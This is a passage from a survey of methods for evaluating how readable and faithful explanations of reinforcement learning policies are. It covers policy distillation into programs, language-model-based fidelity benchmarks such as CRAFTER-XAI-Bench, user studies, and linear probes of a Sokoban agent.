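Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used these methods to produce about 40,000 students. Some 35,000 were for simple control tasks such as CartPole and LunarLander, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, where the policies received the coordinates of objects instead of pixels. There were four classes of student:

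- *Linear policies* take the action with the highest weighted sum of features.
- *Decision trees* test one feature at a time. They had between 4 and 128 nodes.
- *Oblique trees* test combinations of features, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's height.
- *Small neural networks* had between 2 and 16 units in each of two layers.

### Seconds and bytes

Kohler and colleagues used the time each policy takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working through one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Each measure corresponds to one sense of simulatability.

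These measurements mean little unless all the policies are in the same form. Programmers normally run a policy with a single instruction such as "policy.predict(s)", which hides the calculation inside a software library. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that spells out every step. One of their examples is a linear policy for MountainCar, where a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With the features named, it calculates three scores:

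push left = 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575

do nothing = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630

push right = −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. When the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and rolling right at 0.02, the three actions score about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right.

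When Kohler and colleagues measured policies without unfolding them, policies of the same class almost always got similar values, even if one had many times more parameters than another. The format in which a policy is written can also affect how long it takes to make a decision. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), trees with 64 tests took an average of 236 microseconds per decision in a standard library and 79 as plain Python programs, although a person would have to follow the same tests in both.

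### No class of policy is the most readable

Once unfolded, trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by inference time, but a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when the measure was size.

The trade-off between readability and reward also varied by task. In LunarLander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network offered the best compromise. In Pong, a tree offered the best compromise, and only policies above a minimum level of readability solved the game. This may be because simple policies are less likely to overfit. None of the student policies solved Seaquest, where the state has 180 features. The number of features was the best predictor, on both measures, of how readable a good policy for a task would be.

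Kohler and colleagues validated their measures by comparing their results with earlier user studies, without testing new participants. Those studies had found that people understand trees more easily than models built from equations, and that a model's size affects how readable people consider it. The studies concerned classifiers, so they did not ask anyone to follow a policy through a whole episode.

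The comparison is also too easy to pass. Trees do better on inference time, which matches the user studies. Neural networks sometimes do better on size, and Kohler and colleagues count this as agreement with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree. But Lipton gave no data from readers. If a result in either direction counts as support, the comparison provides little evidence that inference time or size tracks what people find readable.

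A policy's running time and size in bytes may not reflect how easily people can read it. A computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 almost as quickly as it compares two numbers, but most people find the multiplication much harder. Writing "velocity" instead of "s[1]" makes a program easier to read but increases its size in bytes. People can also simplify what they read. At the bottom of the valley, the three MountainCar equations amount to "push right unless the car is already rolling left", except at very low speeds and speeds near the maximum. Neither measure would account for this simpler description.

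Researchers could test the time measure by giving people policies of different classes and sizes and checking whether their response times rise with the computer's. Some studies already time people. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose, and recorded their accuracy and response times. Qian and colleagues also timed each answer.

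Proxies of this kind remain common. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) builds on the work of Kohler and colleagues and adds the number of leaves as a measure. It found that cutting branches could simplify a tree without an immediate loss of reward, but cutting too many reduced reward. It calls for user studies to find out which measures correlate with human understanding.

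### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, measure readability by whether a language model can explain a program well enough for another model to rebuild it. Their LINT score uses GPT-4 in three roles. An explainer is given the program and told to describe it in ordinary language, without using jargon or going line by line. A verifier checks the description for programming terms and requests a new one if it finds any. A reconstructor then writes a program using only the description and the rules of the programming language.

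If B(π, π′) is the similarity in behaviour between the original program π and the rebuilt program π′, the LINT score for a set of n programs is:

LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(π, π′)

The reconstructor makes five attempts at each program, and only the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the scores, so they deliberately made some programs harder to read. They began with ten standard problems in C, such as calculating factorials. The models perfectly rebuilt all ten ordinary programs but none of the ten obfuscated versions, which were winning entries in a contest for unreadable code. This was an easy test because if one model recognises a factorial program and names it, another can write one from the name alone.

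The test on policies was harder. It took programs that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, and inserted lines that did not change how the programs played. The table shows results for 20 computer-written programs. The last column shows how similar the original programs were to others picked at random from the same set.

| Measure | Original | 10 useless lines | 23 useless lines | Random program |
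|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Same match results | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| Difference in units and resources | 0.133 | 0.272 | 0.418 | 0.418 |

For the last measure, lower is better. Scores worsened as the programs became more cluttered, and the same happened with ten programs written by people. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs were no closer to the originals than a random program. An action score of 0.73 therefore means that the description conveyed almost nothing specific, even though the score sounds high.

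The check shows that LINT responds to clutter. But counting lines would have ranked the three versions in the same order, so the check does not show that LINT improves on this much simpler measure. It also does not show that LINT can rank ordinary programs of similar length, which is what researchers would want it to do. People might also handle useless lines differently from LINT, since a programmer who notices that a line does nothing can ignore it.

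Another doubt comes from a published example in which the original program specifies a direction for each type of unit it trains: up for workers, towards the enemy for heavy units and left for light ones. The explainer's description omits all three directions, yet the rebuilt program has them right. The reconstructor must have relied on something else, perhaps the description of the programming language or a lucky guess in one of its five attempts. A person who read only the explainer's description would not have known the directions.

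Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may have more knowledge of strategy games, and less of an unfamiliar programming language, than the people a program is meant to teach. They still regard user studies as the gold standard.

### One driving policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested how much the presentation of a policy matters to people. They presented the same policy, a three-level decision tree for driving a simulated car on a motorway, in four formats: a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a program of if-else statements. People had specified the policy by hand, so all four formats described exactly what the car did, and fidelity could not explain any difference between them.

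The 231 participants, recruited online, watched short clips and predicted the car's next few actions, first without an explanation and then with one of the four. They answered four questions each time and rated their confidence from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer added the confidence rating to their score, and a wrong one subtracted it. The final score was the total with the explanation minus the total without it. Someone who changed a wrong answer given with confidence 0.6 to a right one with confidence 0.8 would gain 1.4 points.

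People who saw the tree answered an estimated 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four prediction questions correctly than those who saw either text. However, people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and the program as harder to use than the other three formats.

The simplified text helped more with prediction, relative to the tree and the program, among participants with little computer science experience than among those with more. Participants with more experience also had a weaker preference for text over the program. Only 46 participants reported any experience, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

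Before the task, each participant had watched a one-minute video of the same policy, in which the car either reached a finish line or crashed. People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to using the agent, but they did not rate the explanation as significantly less useful or score significantly worse on prediction. Attitude ratings can therefore depend on how the agent happened to perform in one clip.

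These findings make it hard to justify giving a policy a single readability score. The tree diagram and the if-else program involve the same tests in the same order, so the unfolded policy would have the same inference time for both, yet people found the diagram easier to use. The best format also depended on the reader, which inference time and size in bytes don't take into account.

### Editing a policy, and a rule the expert did not use

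People who understand a program should be able to change its behaviour as they intend. The 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues demonstrates this with INTERPRETER, a method that distils networks into oblique trees written as Python programs. One of its Pong programs used the opponent's paddle height in one of six tests, the same shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues had found in neural agents. Replacing that height with the ball's height stopped the program from failing when the opponent stood still. In Seaquest, an added line made the submarine surface once it had picked up a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

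The researchers made these edits themselves and already knew about both flaws, so the edits do not show that a newcomer could have found the flaws. The paper also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies produced by four methods. They rated INTERPRETER's policy highest for interpretability and trust, but these ratings are self-reports.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why a readable program needs a separate fidelity check. INTERPRETER distilled a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives set amounts of fertiliser 39, 45 and 80 days after planting, into a program that matched every one of the expert's actions. But the program tests quantities such as soil nitrogen minus days since planting, nitrogen minus grain weight, and nitrogen minus plant biomass, and never the number of days alone. A reader could easily conclude that the expert considers grain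 weight, although the rule depends only on days since planting.

### Why good play does not guarantee fidelity

In their 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues selected the student with the highest reward in each class. That makes sense for a policy that will replace the network, but Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that distillation methods built around reward can produce poor explanations.

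A tree trained with Q-DAgger can often disagree with the agent yet lose almost no reward, because Q-DAgger gives little weight to states where the choice of action matters little. Suppose two actions have values of 10 and 9.9 in one state, and 10 and −50 in another. The weights are the differences, 0.1 and 60, so the second state counts 600 times as much in training. A small tree will use its few tests to get the second state right and may choose either action in the first.

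Liu and colleagues' method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the student's return for differing from the agent:

penalty = η × (π(a|s) − π′(a|s))²

Here π(a|s) and π′(a|s) are the probabilities that the agent and the student give to action a in state s, and η sets how much fidelity matters. FIPE and VIPER, a tree method based on Q-DAgger, were compared in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. The table gives each student's win rate and how often its actions match the agent's.

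| Student | 3 marines: wins | 3 marines: agreement | 8 marines: wins | 8 marines: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE nearest neighbours | 94.4% | 92.3% | 64.3% | 77.4% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

With three marines, the VIPER tree won most of its battles while disagreeing with the agent on a third of its decisions. With eight marines, all four students matched the agent about equally often, but their win rates ranged from almost zero to 79%, and the student with the highest agreement lost three quarters of its battles.

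FIPE improved agreement by 23 percentage points in the small battle but by less than three in the large one. The students that won most often in the large battle were also harder to read than a tree. A nearest-neighbour policy compares each state with thousands of stored examples, and a support vector machine separates actions with boundaries in many dimensions.

### Running a policy graph as an agent

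A policy graph, like the graphs of xSRL, shows which actions an agent takes in a set of simplified states and which states those actions lead to. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) calls these graphs transparent surrogates for the agent. A program can answer questions such as "What will you do when the pole is falling left?" by looking up the most common action in the graph.

Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, worried that answers from a policy graph could sound sensible but have nothing to do with the agent. They tested the graphs by having a program play CartPole, looking up the current state in the graph at each step and using the graph's answer as its action.

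The first graphs described states with ten true-or-false statements, taken from earlier work, and often let the pole fall. The statements could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving, a gap that people reading the answers might never have noticed. After the researchers added two statements for this case, the graphs kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the agents.

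The agents and graphs had nearly equal success rates but differed considerably. They faced the same starting situations, but the correlation between how much they moved the cart was only 0.26. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the graphs also succeeded more often than the agents they were supposed to describe. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graphs explain an agent's general strategy but may not explain individual runs.

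A mixed policy that picked at random between the agent and its graph at every step succeeded in 72.95% of runs. When random actions replaced the graph's, the success rate fell to 5.54%. This shows that the graph's actions were compatible with the agent's, but two competent controllers could probably take turns balancing a pole even if they worked on different principles.

### Turning sentences into rules

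In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to explanations in words. Their method labels each feature of a state as, for example, low, medium or high, and groups the states in which an agent took a given action. It then fills in a template to produce sentences such as "I do this action when interference is low and throughput is high". A program turns these sentences into rules. If a state fits the conditions for several actions, the rules give the action the agent took most often under those conditions.

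Researchers can use the rules to measure how often the sentences predict the agent's action and how well an agent that followed them would perform. In CartPole, basic rules with two labels per feature matched 73% of the agent's actions but earned only 17% of the highest reward recorded, because a few mistakes at critical moments let the pole fall. In MountainCar, rules with five labels matched 92% of actions and reached the goal in some episodes.

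In a simulation of mobile phone antennas, the less faithful rules performed better. Rules that matched 70% of the agent's actions earned a total reward of 10.88, close to the agent's 11.08, while rules that matched 80% earned 10.10.

Terra and colleagues also count the conditions in each explanation, since long explanations are tiring to read, and the conditions that appear under more than one action, since these are ambiguous. On average across all four tasks, using six labels per feature instead of two raised the F1 score, a measure of how well the rules predict each action, from 59 to 75 and lengthened the explanations from about 15 conditions to 21. Each condition can join several statements with "and". No participants read the explanations, so it is unclear whether people could use the added accuracy.

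## Using language models to test explanations of Crafter agents

Terra and colleagues could turn their explanations into rules because every sentence came from a template. Ordinary prose has no fixed form, so a reader has to work out what it implies about the agent. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, then run the agent to check whether the implications are true. They built their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, to test explanations without human evaluation.

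The explanations come from assistants that answer users' questions about an agent, such as why it is collecting wood. A language model chooses some explanation methods, runs them and writes up the results in plain English. Kim and colleagues worry that such an assistant can turn unreliable output into a fluent, convincing but wrong account.

### Three agents and ten questions

Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player makes tools, sleeps, fights or avoids monsters, and gathers materials such as wood, stone, iron and diamonds. Some materials can only be gathered with tools made from others (mining iron requires a stone pickaxe), so an action may make sense only as preparation for something much later.

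The benchmark has three DQN agents, each with a different reward. The Diamond Seeker's reward emphasises achievements related to diamonds, the Item Hoarder earns more for a larger inventory, and the Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. The agents are designed so that general knowledge of Crafter should not be enough to explain any of them. In one example, two of them take the same action in the same state for different reasons. Instead of pixels, the agents receive a symbolic description of the game, which covers a 9 × 7 map of the surrounding squares, the player's inventory and health, the light level and the achievements so far.

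Each of the 41 scenarios combines an agent, a state and a question. There are only ten different questions, of four kinds.

| Kind of question | Scenarios | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 10 | Why does the model craft a pickaxe instead of a sword? |
| What if | 11 | Does the model change its action if its inventory is empty? |
| Counterfactual | 10 | When will the model sleep? |
| Plan | 10 | What is the model's future plan? |

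### From an explanation to a fidelity score

The fidelity score takes four steps:

1. A language model called Qwen3-32B, the evaluator, reads the state, the question and the explanation.
2. It picks out claims about the agent's behaviour and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim, an edit to the state that would test it, and the action the agent should take after the edit.
3. A program makes each edit and runs the agent's policy on the result.
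4. The program compares the policy's action with the predicted one.

The score is the share of the five predictions that turn out to be correct.

Suppose the explanation is that the Pacifist walks away from zombies even when it has a sword. The evaluator might put a zombie to the agent's left, add a sword to the agent's inventory and predict that the agent will move right. If the agent attacks instead, the prediction is wrong. An explanation that leads to two correct predictions out of five scores 0.4.

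This tests simulatability with a language model as the reader. The evaluator selects what to test, but its judgement does not affect whether a prediction is correct.

The benchmark's three usability scores, by contrast, are the language model's own judgements. It rates each explanation from 1 to 5 for informativeness, relevance to the question and fluency, and a program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For informativeness, the model is instructed to imagine how confident a user would feel about predicting what the agent will do, whether or not the explanation is correct. The informativeness score therefore resembles a self-report measure, except that a language model estimates what people would report.

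### Fluent explanations with low fidelity

Kim and colleagues compared six ways to produce explanations. The tools in the table are SHAP feature scores, HIGHLIGHTS summaries, a search for counterfactuals, and a program that edits the state and runs the policy. The dashboard shows output from the first three without commentary.

| Source of the explanation | Fidelity | Informativeness | Relevance | Fluency |
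|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools and a fixed workflow | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fixed workflow plus general reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Fixed workflow plus claim checking | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

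Each score is an average over all the scenarios and three runs, so each fidelity score is based on 615 predictions. The language model without tools got about 86 of them right. It was given the state, the agent's action and how highly the agent valued the main alternatives, but had to supply the reasons from general knowledge of the game. Its explanations were still almost perfectly fluent, and the evaluator rated them highly informative.

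Access to the tools barely improved fidelity. The usability scores would not have helped identify the best method, because the fixed workflow scored 0.90 for informativeness both with and without claim checking.

### Checking a claim about a stone pickaxe

The claim-checking method, Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), automates much of the testing that Atrey and colleagues recommended for saliency maps. The language model drafts an answer and splits it into separate claims. It marks which ones rest only on its own knowledge or on tools that can mislead, such as SHAP, and plans up to three tests for each. It then edits the state, runs the policy and labels each claim corroborated, refuted or inconclusive. The final answer should keep the corroborated claims, drop or rewrite the refuted ones, and either omit the inconclusive ones or express them with uncertainty.

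Kim and colleagues outline how a language model could test the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron, though they do not report a result. The language model could remove everything related to iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still made the pickaxe, that would count against the claim, while a different action would support it.

Removing iron could lead to a wrong conclusion whether or not the agent's action changes. An agent that has learned to prepare for mining iron might make the pickaxe before any iron is in view. Removing iron would then not change its action, and FAX would discard a true claim. If the action did change, that would show that iron affects this decision, but not that the agent is trying to collect it. Adding iron to the inventory would be a useful second test, since an agent that already has plenty may no longer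 need the pickaxe.

FAX also rewrites its answer after the checks, so the rewriting alone might have raised the score. To check this, Kim and colleagues took the same drafts and asked the language model to reflect on what to keep, revise or remove, without running any tests. They then scored all three versions together. The original drafts and the versions revised after reflection both scored 0.18, while FAX scored 0.40. FAX did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios and worse in four.

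The FAX explanations in this comparison are the same ones that scored 0.46 in the main results, but their score changed because the evaluator wrote new predictions. The reflection score in the table comes from the later run, so 0.40 against 0.18 is the fairer comparison, and the difference is still large.

This is good evidence that running the agent helps, but weaker evidence that testing specific claims helps, because FAX also gathered more information about the agent than the other methods did. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control in which a language model ran the agent equally often without testing specific claims. FAX also uses more tokens (words or parts of words), about 38,700 per question compared with 14,900 for the same workflow without checking.

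### Each explanation sets its own exam

The evaluator derives its predictions from the explanation, so each explanation gets a different test. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may get an easier test than one that describes the agent's whole strategy. FAX could therefore benefit by deleting claims that are hard to get right. Its informativeness score did not fall, which is weak evidence that it doesn't do this, but that score is only the evaluator's impression. Kim and colleagues suggest adding a fixed set of test states that does not depend on the explanation.

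FAX and the fidelity score use the same state editor, which can give FAX an advantage. A FAX explanation can report that the agent moves left when it has no wood, because the language model has just tested the agent with its wood removed. If the evaluator proposes the same edit and predicts "left", the prediction must be right, since the policy always picks the same action in the same state. Black Occlusion maps had a similar advantage when Huber and colleagues tested them on black screens.

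In a separate experiment on classifiers for diabetes, credit and reoffending, Kim and colleagues accounted for this problem by counting a prediction that copied an edit from the explanation as only 0.3 of a normal one. They describe no such discount for Crafter. In the classifier experiment, FAX scored 0.70, about the same as the workflow without checking (0.71). The two experiments differ in many ways, so these scores do not show that copying explains the Crafter result. Rescoring the Crafter explanations without copied edits would show how much of the gain remains.

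The benchmark also lacks a baseline that always predicts the agent's original action. Many edits probably leave the action unchanged, so this baseline might do much better than random guessing, which would be right about 6% of the time because Crafter has 17 actions. Without the baseline's score, it is hard to tell how good 0.46 is.

Some edits may also produce impossible states, because the editor changes the agent's input rather than the game itself. The input lists both achievements and inventory, so if the evaluator adds an iron pickaxe without marking the achievement for making one, the agent receives a combination that could never occur in play. Such tests are inconclusive under FAX's rules, but the fidelity score counts every prediction as right or wrong.

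### What the evaluator already knows

An evaluator with good general knowledge can predict a model's behaviour even when the explanation is useless. In the classifier experiment, explanations from the language model without tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX, although the language model could not examine the classifiers. It presumably did well because the classifiers had learned familiar patterns, such as the link between glucose and diabetes. Kim and colleagues then removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 in their text, while FAX scored 0.71.

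Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied this problem in text classifiers in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). They asked language models to predict a classifier's labels, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half the time. A language model that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference.

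The content of the explanation sometimes hardly mattered. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method associated "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that label. Both methods had an average score of 0.712 on a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

Hiding the class names did not solve the problem. When Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_1", the best explanations only identified which profession each label stood for and gave no information about how the classifier worked.

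The experiments used fairly small language models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones might use explanations better. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on unfamiliar tasks, where general knowledge is less useful. CRAFTER-XAI-Bench partly does this by giving its agents unusual rewards. The language model without tools scored 0.14, so guessing from general knowledge probably does not work well on this benchmark.

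Swapping explanations between agents would be a stricter test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* did this with language models that answer questions about a passage. Reading Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved another language model's predictions of Llama's answers by 24 percentage points. The same reasoning improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18 points, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. In Crafter, researchers could give the evaluator an explanation of the Item Hoarder and have it predict the Diamond Seeker's behavior. If the score barely fell, the explanation would contain little that was specific to the Item Hoarder.

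Kim and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to check whether their results depended on the evaluator. FAX again scored highest, at 0.28, followed by the dashboard at 0.17. The two evaluators' scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues call this moderate, though some statistical guidelines would call it poor. FAX's lead therefore seems fairly secure, but its size depends heavily on the evaluator. Both evaluators also belong to the same family as the model that wrote the explanations, and a model from another company might interpret them differently.

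### Comparing language models with human readers

The Crafter benchmark had no human participants. The closest comparison between people and language models is about question answering rather than agents. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

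| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The explanations made people much more confident but hardly more accurate. No group saw the questions twice without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing them again. The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations could also mislead. One person noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a plausible detail can lead people away from a correct prediction.

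Two other language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, made the same kind of predictions on a larger set of questions. Explanations from GPT-4 appeared to help them far more than they helped people. Averaged over the published results for different kinds of question and explanation, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points. But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. The share of questions that GPT-4.1 answered also rose by about 17 points. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy rose by only about 3 points, close to the human gain of 2. (This comparison is rough, because GPT-4.1 answered more questions once it had the explanations.)

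People and language models often made different predictions, even though their average gains were similar. GPT-3.5 agreed with the volunteers 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. For GPT-4.1, the stronger model, the published breakdown implies about 57% in both cases. Random yes-or-no answers would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was especially low when the related question changed an assumption in the original one, with GPT-3.5 matching the volunteers only 35% of the time without explanations and 30% with them.

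Language models can also be poor substitutes for people in tasks that do not involve explanations. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o prompted to act as a participant. They found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from simulating people accurately.

### Expert and model judges on LunarLander

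Another study did use agents, but its human and model judges scored the explanations instead of making predictions from them. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) had language models explain single actions in CartPole and LunarLander. Each prompt described the state, the action and how the game works, and included a gradient-based estimate of how much each feature had influenced the agent.

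Experts scored every explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness and for fidelity. Soundness measures whether the explanation correctly describes what the action does and how it serves the agent's goal. Fidelity measures whether it mentions the features that the gradient method ranked highest. For example, if that method ranked the lander's angle and rotation highest, an explanation that the agent fired its left engine to reduce a left tilt and leftward rotation would score 2 for fidelity, and one that mentioned only the tilt would score 1.

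This is a much weaker measure of fidelity than the Crafter score, because nobody runs the agent to check the explanation. If the gradient method is wrong about the agent, an explanation can get a perfect score by repeating the mistake.

For LunarLander, Belouadah and colleagues compared the experts' scores for 198 explanations with the majority vote of three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1).

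| | Soundness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Models gave the same score as the experts | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Experts gave the top score | 74.7% | 70.7% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.627 | 0.611 |

The agreement in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because a program that gave every explanation the top score would have matched the experts almost as often as the language models did (second row). Weighted kappa is a better measure because it corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Values slightly above 0.6 show that the models' scores contained real information. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 0.77, which does not match its own results table.

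The models were least reliable on partly sound explanations, which needed the most careful judgement. They correctly identified only one of the 12 that experts considered partly sound, compared with 25 of the 38 that experts considered unsound. Some mistakes were about wording. For example, the models treated "assists rightward movement" as contradicting the game description's "increases rightward movement", although the two mean the same thing here. They also gave full marks to some fluent explanations that combined one accurate statement with several vague ones.

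The errors over wording mostly disappeared when the judge and the writer of the explanation came from the same model family. This could be a concern for CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, where Qwen models both wrote and interpreted the explanations, because a human reader might not understand the wording the way a related model does.

The language models were better at ranking the systems that produced the explanations, with rank correlations of 0.82 for soundness and 0.77 for fidelity. They may be good enough for choosing between explanation systems, because errors on individual explanations partly average out, but they are unreliable for catching a single misleading explanation.

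Neither study of agents tested whether people could use the explanations to predict what an agent would do. Kim and colleagues accept that their benchmark needs such a study to confirm that higher scores mean better human understanding. The edited states already provide much of the material for one. Researchers would mainly need to draw them as game screens, because few people could picture a Crafter scene from a list of 104 features.

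## Checking readings of the internals of Sokoban and chess agents

The Crafter tests checked explanations against what the agents did. Some researchers instead search the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a state, for concepts that people understand, such as a planned route or a threat to a queen. Usually the researchers themselves or a few experts judge the results.

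*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test whether a Sokoban agent plans ahead. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance. Its network runs three rounds of calculation, called ticks, before each move, and earlier studies had found that agents of this type play better with extra ticks. Planning would explain this improvement, but so might simpler rules of thumb that work better with more calculation.

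### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activations contain information about the concept in a form a weighted sum can extract.

The Sokoban agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board. If g is the list of activations for one square, the probe gives each possible answer k a score:

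score(k) = w_k · g

Here w_k is a list of 32 learned weights, and the probe outputs the answer with the highest score. Suppose a square had only two activations, 3 and −1. If the weights were 0.5 and −1 for "right", and −0.5 and 0.2 for "never", the scores would be 2.5 and −1.7, and the probe would output "right".

Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts:

- *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".
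- *Agent approach direction* is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, or "never".

The correct label for each square depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. As a baseline, they trained similar probes on the board description the agent receives.

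The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe that always predicted it would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels, which gives each direction as much weight as "never". The table shows averages calculated from their published figures.

| Concept | Squares the probe sees | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Board only |
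|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent approach | 3 × 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box push | 3 × 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the input helps the baseline far more than it helps the other probes, so the network seems to store most of its information about a square at that square's own position.

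The baseline is rather weak, though, because its probe receives only the contents of one square, such as a wall or a box, while the agent's activations for that square can combine information from much of the board. Activations from an untrained network would have been a fairer comparison. Bush and colleagues come close to this by probing the agent after every million steps early in its training, which shows the information emerging as the agent learns.

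### Arrows that look like plans

Bush and colleagues drew each direction the probes predicted as an arrow on its square. The arrows usually joined into paths that led boxes to particular targets, often early in an episode.

They then watched the arrows change from tick to tick, mostly in levels they had designed to make plans easy to see. Some paths grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one level, the arrows first showed a short route for a box down a corridor to a target, but the box would have blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. After more ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the agent evaluating a plan and rejecting it. They conclude that the agent has learned something like a parallel search from both ends.

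They also tested whether the arrows became more accurate as the agent had more time to compute. They made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 ticks of computation, and compared the arrows after each tick with what the agent later did. Over 1,000 episodes, the macro F1 score rose with the number of ticks, which is good evidence that the network gradually refines a prediction of its own behaviour.

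The arrow sequences are weaker evidence that the agent evaluates plans. Information about distant walls may take several ticks to reach a square, so the first route might reflect only what is nearby. The probe must also choose an answer for every square, so a slight preference produces the same arrow as a strong one. And only the researchers interpreted the arrows. They could have mixed these sequences with others from a barely trained agent and asked outsiders to pick out the ones in which a plan was revised, without telling them which agent produced each sequence.

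### Why a probe can succeed on information the agent does not use

Suppose a lander's network encodes the lander's horizontal position, but its choice of engine depends only on speed. A probe could read the position perfectly, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent uses position to choose an engine. A probe can also pick up something that is correlated with the concept. If the lander were always fast when it was high, a probe for height might be reading speed instead.

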